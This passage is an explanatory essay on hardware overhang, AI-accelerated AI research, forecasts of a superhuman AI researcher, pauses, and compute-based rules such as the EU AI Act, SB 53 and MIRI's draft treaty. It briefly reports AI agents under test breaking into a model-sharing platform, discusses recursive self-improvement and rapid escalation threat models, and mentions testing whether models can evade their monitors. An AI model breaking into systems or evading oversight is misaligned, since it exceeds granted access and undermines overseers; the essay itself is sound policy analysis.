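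METR's finding supports the idea that software can improve much faster without a matching increase in the size of training runs. It doesn't show what would happen with a fixed number of chips, because laboratories also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more research compute to test their additional ideas. Counting that compute reduces AI's own share of the acceleration to less than half. By Tadepalli's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, and compute accounts for 45 per cent of the gain.

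By the same formula, a 1.7-fold increase in progress with fixed compute would require 2.6 times as much research labour, so AI would need to have had that large an effect on labour to cause most of the acceleration by itself. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated in the spring of 2026 that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times. A 1.6-fold increase in labour alone would speed up progress by only 1.3 times. Anthropic's models have improved since then, but the gap makes it plausible that more research compute also contributed.

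METR's researchers found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), also stresses that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. But Anthropic was rapidly increasing its spending on compute at the time, and a shortage of chips for experiments would be much easier to see in a laboratory that had stopped adding chips.

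Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. She calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the formula with limited replacement would also allow the rate of progress to double, with hardly any further acceleration until the laboratory obtained more compute.

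The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply in response. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's report, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November.

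All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at almost all tasks before 2028. The table lists some of the methods behind the new forecast.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
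|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Fit the group's own model to the 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

These dates are less independent than they look. The forecasters called METR's report the most important influence on their views, and much of the other evidence also comes from Anthropic. The forecasters had not worked out why their earlier model failed to predict the result.

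The trends also come from a period in which Anthropic was adding chips quickly, so extending them doesn't show how fast software would improve on fixed hardware. If the forecasts are right, AI capability could rise very quickly within a year or two. But the cause would be an existing feedback loop between better models, more research and more chips, rather than new software suddenly making use of idle hardware.

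## What the argument implies for pauses and limits on chips

If spare hardware could make human-level AI arrive more suddenly, governments and developers have a reason to care how much spare hardware exists. Some people conclude that developers should hurry, so that human-level AI arrives while chips are still scarce. Others add that a pause would be dangerous because chips would accumulate during it. And if human-level AI needs very little compute, it may fall outside laws and treaties that regulate AI projects by how much compute they use.

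### The case for haste

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known case for building AGI soon in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023. A LessWrong discussion, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, quotes the main passage. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that AGI arrives soon but then takes a long time to become much more powerful. He argued that if AGI came soon, developers would find it easier to coordinate and there would be "less of a compute overhang", which would make the takeoff slower.

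The argument from overhang has four premises:

1. The world's stock of hardware will keep growing whether or not AI improves.
2. The more spare hardware there is when human-level AI arrives, the more sudden the change will be.
3. Gradual change is safer than sudden change.
4. A month before the change begins is worth less than a month while it is under way.

OpenAI's essay supports the third premise by pointing out that a gradual transition gives people time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and pass laws. Supporters of the fourth premise say that researchers learn most about safety by experimenting on powerful systems, and that regulators tend to act only once they can see a problem.

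The argument needs the fourth premise because moving faster now leaves less time before the transition. If a six-month pause now made the later transition three months shorter, people would gain six months before the transition and lose three during it. They would have three more months overall, so the pause would be a mistake only if a month during the transition were worth more than twice as much as a month before it.

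One reader in the LessWrong discussion was puzzled by Altman's reasoning, because developers in 2023 could still make their training runs much larger, so AGI arriving soon would leave a large surplus of compute. Another reader thought Altman meant that after ten years of delay, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Both can be right, because building AGI sooner reduces the overhang in running it but may leave a large overhang in training. The same OpenAI essay also suggests that leading developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. If factories kept producing chips, such a limit would enlarge the overhang in training.

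### Whether hardware grows regardless

Events since 2023 have weakened the first premise more than the others. At the average rate Epoch AI measured, the stock of AI chips grew roughly a hundredfold in the four years to the end of 2026. If spending had stayed the same and chips had only doubled in speed every two years, it would have grown about fourfold. Most of the growth came from companies spending more on chips because AI had become useful. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling each year and Anthropic's has been growing even faster.

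Altman helped to weaken the premise by raising money for chip manufacturing. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion asked why someone worried about an overhang would do that, and suspected that the argument rationalised what Altman already wanted to do. Another thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI closer while making coordination harder, so OpenAI had got the short timelines without the expected benefit.

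Chips that are already in use could still supply a sudden expansion of AI. If one H100 could run a human-level system, its developer could outbid most of the people who now rent these chips, so the chips that AI progress has added would still be available. Someone who favours haste therefore could not dismiss the danger by arguing that better AI products keep chips busy and leave few spare, even though the shortage of compute in 2026 supports that claim.

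### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), respond to the case for haste in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that scarce hardware would not keep progress gradual. An AI that took up much of the world's computing power might be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster AIs could soon follow. They think there is a lot of room for such gains because a modern datacentre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

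New chips would take years to manufacture, so any sudden gain would have to come from algorithms. Its size would depend on how far AI can improve software without more hardware, which is still disputed. Their other point about hardware, which doesn't depend on that dispute, is that the chips used to train the system could run many copies of it as soon as training ended, even if there were few chips elsewhere.

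They also reject the fourth premise. Nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and they don't believe that building more AIs as early as possible will solve this. Soares has argued that some of the research has to happen one discovery after another. If so, the years before powerful AI arrives are valuable too, and a short burst of experiments at the end can't replace them.

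Yudkowsky and Soares call Altman's reasoning an "excuse" and say he showed it was hollow by building so much hardware. That is a fair criticism of Altman, but it has no bearing on whether a larger overhang would be dangerous.

### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes thinks it is too late to prevent an overhang by rushing to develop AI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimated that human-level AI could probably run on one gaming card. He accepted that more chips in more hands would make AI harder to govern and speed up its growth, but if his estimate is right, the overhang has already existed for years.

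The strength of this reply depends on the brain estimate. At 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, the stock at the end of 2026 could match about 5 billion brains, and there seems to be little benefit in hurrying to keep that number from rising further. At 10^21 FLOP/s, it could match only about 50. Hardware would then still limit how many copies could run, and hurrying could help preserve that limit, as Altman's argument requires. The case for haste is therefore weakest if the brain estimate is low, which is also when the overhang appears largest.

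### What a two-year pause would store up

People who oppose a pause in AI development often say that AI capabilities would jump when it ended, because developers could use all the accumulated chips at once. The size of the jump would depend on what the pause covered. A ban on large training runs would let chip production and research continue, whereas a broader pause could stop them too.

The stock of chips grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year Epoch AI measured, and at that rate it would be 6.8 times as large after two years. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by an estimated factor of three to six each year, which would compound to a factor of 9 to 36 over two years. Multiplying the growth in chips by the gain from better methods gives the growth in effective compute.

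Both rates would probably fall during a pause in training. Companies would have less reason to buy chips. If they kept adding only 33 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly as many as in 2026, the stock would grow 2.3-fold in two years. Researchers could not test ideas in large runs. If that halved their pace, two years of work would produce one normal year's gain, a factor of three to six. The table includes these lower figures.

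| What stops for two years | Growth in chips | Gain from better methods | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 | 9 to 36 | 61 to 240 |
| Large training runs | 2.3 to 6.8 | 3 to 36 | 7 to 240 |
| Large training runs and chip production | 1 | 3 to 36 | 3 to 36 |
| Training, chip production and research | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pause that stops only training could therefore build up a large overhang. Once it ended, developers would at most catch up with where they would have been without it, perhaps within a few months instead of two years. Without the pause, the same growth would have been spread over several generations of models, and people could have studied each one before the next arrived. The pause gives people two more years before the first of these models arrives, but less time between models.

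At the usual rates, better methods add more to the total than chips do. Stopping chip production as well would remove at most a factor of 6.8, and research could still contribute a factor of 36. It would also be expensive, since customers already want more compute than they can get. Governments might still find chips easier to control than research, because chip production relies on a fragile supply chain with a few essential companies.

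A tenth of the world's chips could already do a training run nearly 200 times larger than 10^26 FLOP. Two years of chip production during a pause would multiply that by at most 6.8, which is a much smaller factor. Anyone who opposes a pause because chips would accumulate during it has to explain why the existing surplus is less of a problem.

Current proposals differ on what should stop. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would stop the largest source of growth in the table. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

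Lifland was answering Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he wants to slow down. He proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and limits on the pace of the most advanced AI. Lifland objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter.

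A short delay adds little to the overhang. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that in late November Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by six weeks. At the rates in the table's first row, effective compute grows by about a third in that time. Faisal also describes a proposal by Amodei that companies should wait a set number of days after training before using their most advanced internal models for AI research. One outcome Yudkowsky and Soares warn about is that the chips that trained a model immediately start running copies of it. Under Amodei's proposal, the copies could still do other work, but they couldn't speed up AI research until the waiting period was over.

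### Laws and treaties that count compute

Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate a training run's FLOP before it starts, but nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Large runs also need many chips, which are hard to hide.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting those used in later stages of training. Developers of models above it must publish safety information about their models, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that California's choices in applying the law will affect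 AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

Neither law stops anyone from training a large model, but MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

| Rule | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP of training | Extra safety duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP of training | Safety and transparency duties |
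| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP of training | Allowed under monitoring |
| MIRI's draft treaty | More than 10^24 FLOP of training, or 10^23 of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must be in monitored facilities |

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold to sixfold per year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in 1.3 to 2.1 years. A law that covered today's most capable models would then no longer cover equally capable new ones.

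This has already begun to happen in California. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that a 10^26 threshold could miss some capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

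The investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would impose costs on smaller developers and give rich laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) also reports his claim that leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times more. Four days later, Anthropic revealed how little compute most of its models had used, and his figure now looks too high for many of the models such a law is meant to cover. A revenue limit like California's would address much of the concern about small companies. But lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for only a year or two of progress, so lawmakers would have to keep revising it.

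### What happens if capable systems need little compute

A low brain estimate does not by itself make a training threshold ineffective, because it is an estimate of the compute needed to run a system rather than train it. It matters more for limits on chips. If a human-level system needs 10^15 FLOP/s, a cluster just within the draft treaty's limit could run 16 copies, provided that they fit in its memory. If the system needs 10^17 FLOP/s, the cluster could run one copy at about a sixth of human speed. A system that stored one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would not fit, because it would need about 1,250 H100s for memory alone.

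Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to do a training run of 10^24 FLOP and about 500 years to do one of 10^26. An unmonitored cluster therefore can't reproduce today's leading models. To train one within a year, its owners would need methods about 500 times more efficient, which at recent rates would take between three and a half and just under six years to develop. MIRI's draft also restricts research into better training methods, because a limit on chips would otherwise become less effective every year.

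Byrnes's scenario leaves much less room for limits on chips to work. He expects someone to find a method that needs about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in five weeks. Monitoring large clusters would also do little about systems that run on gaming cards. He noted that about 130,000 RTX 4090s had been sold by early 2023, apparently mostly to individuals, and thought that controlling them would take "totalitarian-level surveillance".

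Byrnes also considered two arguments for focusing on large clusters. One is that the first human-level systems will be so inefficient that they can barely run on the largest clusters. He replied that people do far more experiments on small clusters, so a start-up or university group might find a much more efficient method first. The other is that a system on a large cluster will always be more capable than one on a gaming card, so responsible organisations can use it to protect everyone else. Byrnes doubted that they would, and pointed out that governments have not stopped dangerous research on viruses despite having the power to. The first argument fits the evidence better so far, since the most capable models still come from companies with very large clusters.

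Anthropic's disclosure also matters for proposed treaties that let research continue, such as Plan A from the AI Futures Project. As backslashN describes it, developers would publish algorithmic improvements, which would be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If powerful models take less compute than the AI Futures Project assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the group assumed and that a pause could not last as long.

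A third commenter, Vladimir Nesov, was less worried. The compute that matters is the amount needed for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic's strongest models may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Nesov guessed that one of them took 3 × 10^26, and that newer methods could reproduce it with about 10^26, which is still 100 times MIRI's limit for a single run. On this guess, a treaty with a limit that low would still cover models of that strength for several years, but California's threshold would soon stop covering them.

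### Measuring capability instead

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a particular milestone. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. Here it is measured after pretraining, the first stage of training, before the model learns by trial and error to solve problems and work as an assistant. Unlike a FLOP threshold, such a limit takes account of improvements in pretraining methods, because a more efficient developer reaches it with less compute.

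Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it doesn't measure anything a model learns later. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used, which compare loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
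| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same loss, but o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o because of its later training. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the better model. Kaplan also warned that such a limit could push developers towards smaller models with heavier later training, which might be less safe.

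In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought the limit would still be better than nothing and could be part of a larger set of rules, but they worried that developers could cheat. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would presumably be worse at predicting ordinary text and so stay within the limit.

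Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements. Developers would report a score for the finished model's capabilities, test whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside each company would check the results, including those for unreleased models. The measurement of research speedup is the most relevant to a sudden jump, because it could show progress accelerating even if training runs stayed the same size.

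An earlier proposal, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, would also track how companies divide their compute between uses. Outsiders could then estimate how many chips a company might quickly move to a new system. The size of an overhang in running AI systems depends on that number, which can't be estimated from chip sales alone.

These measurements have practical disadvantages compared with a FLOP threshold. A developer can test a model's capabilities only after training part of it, so a test can delay a release or the next training run but can't stop the developer from creating a dangerous model. Auditors also need access to the developer's staff and systems, which a secret project would not give them. Inspectors looking for a secret project would still have to start with chips, electricity use and buildings, and the fewer chips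 it needed, the harder it would be to find.
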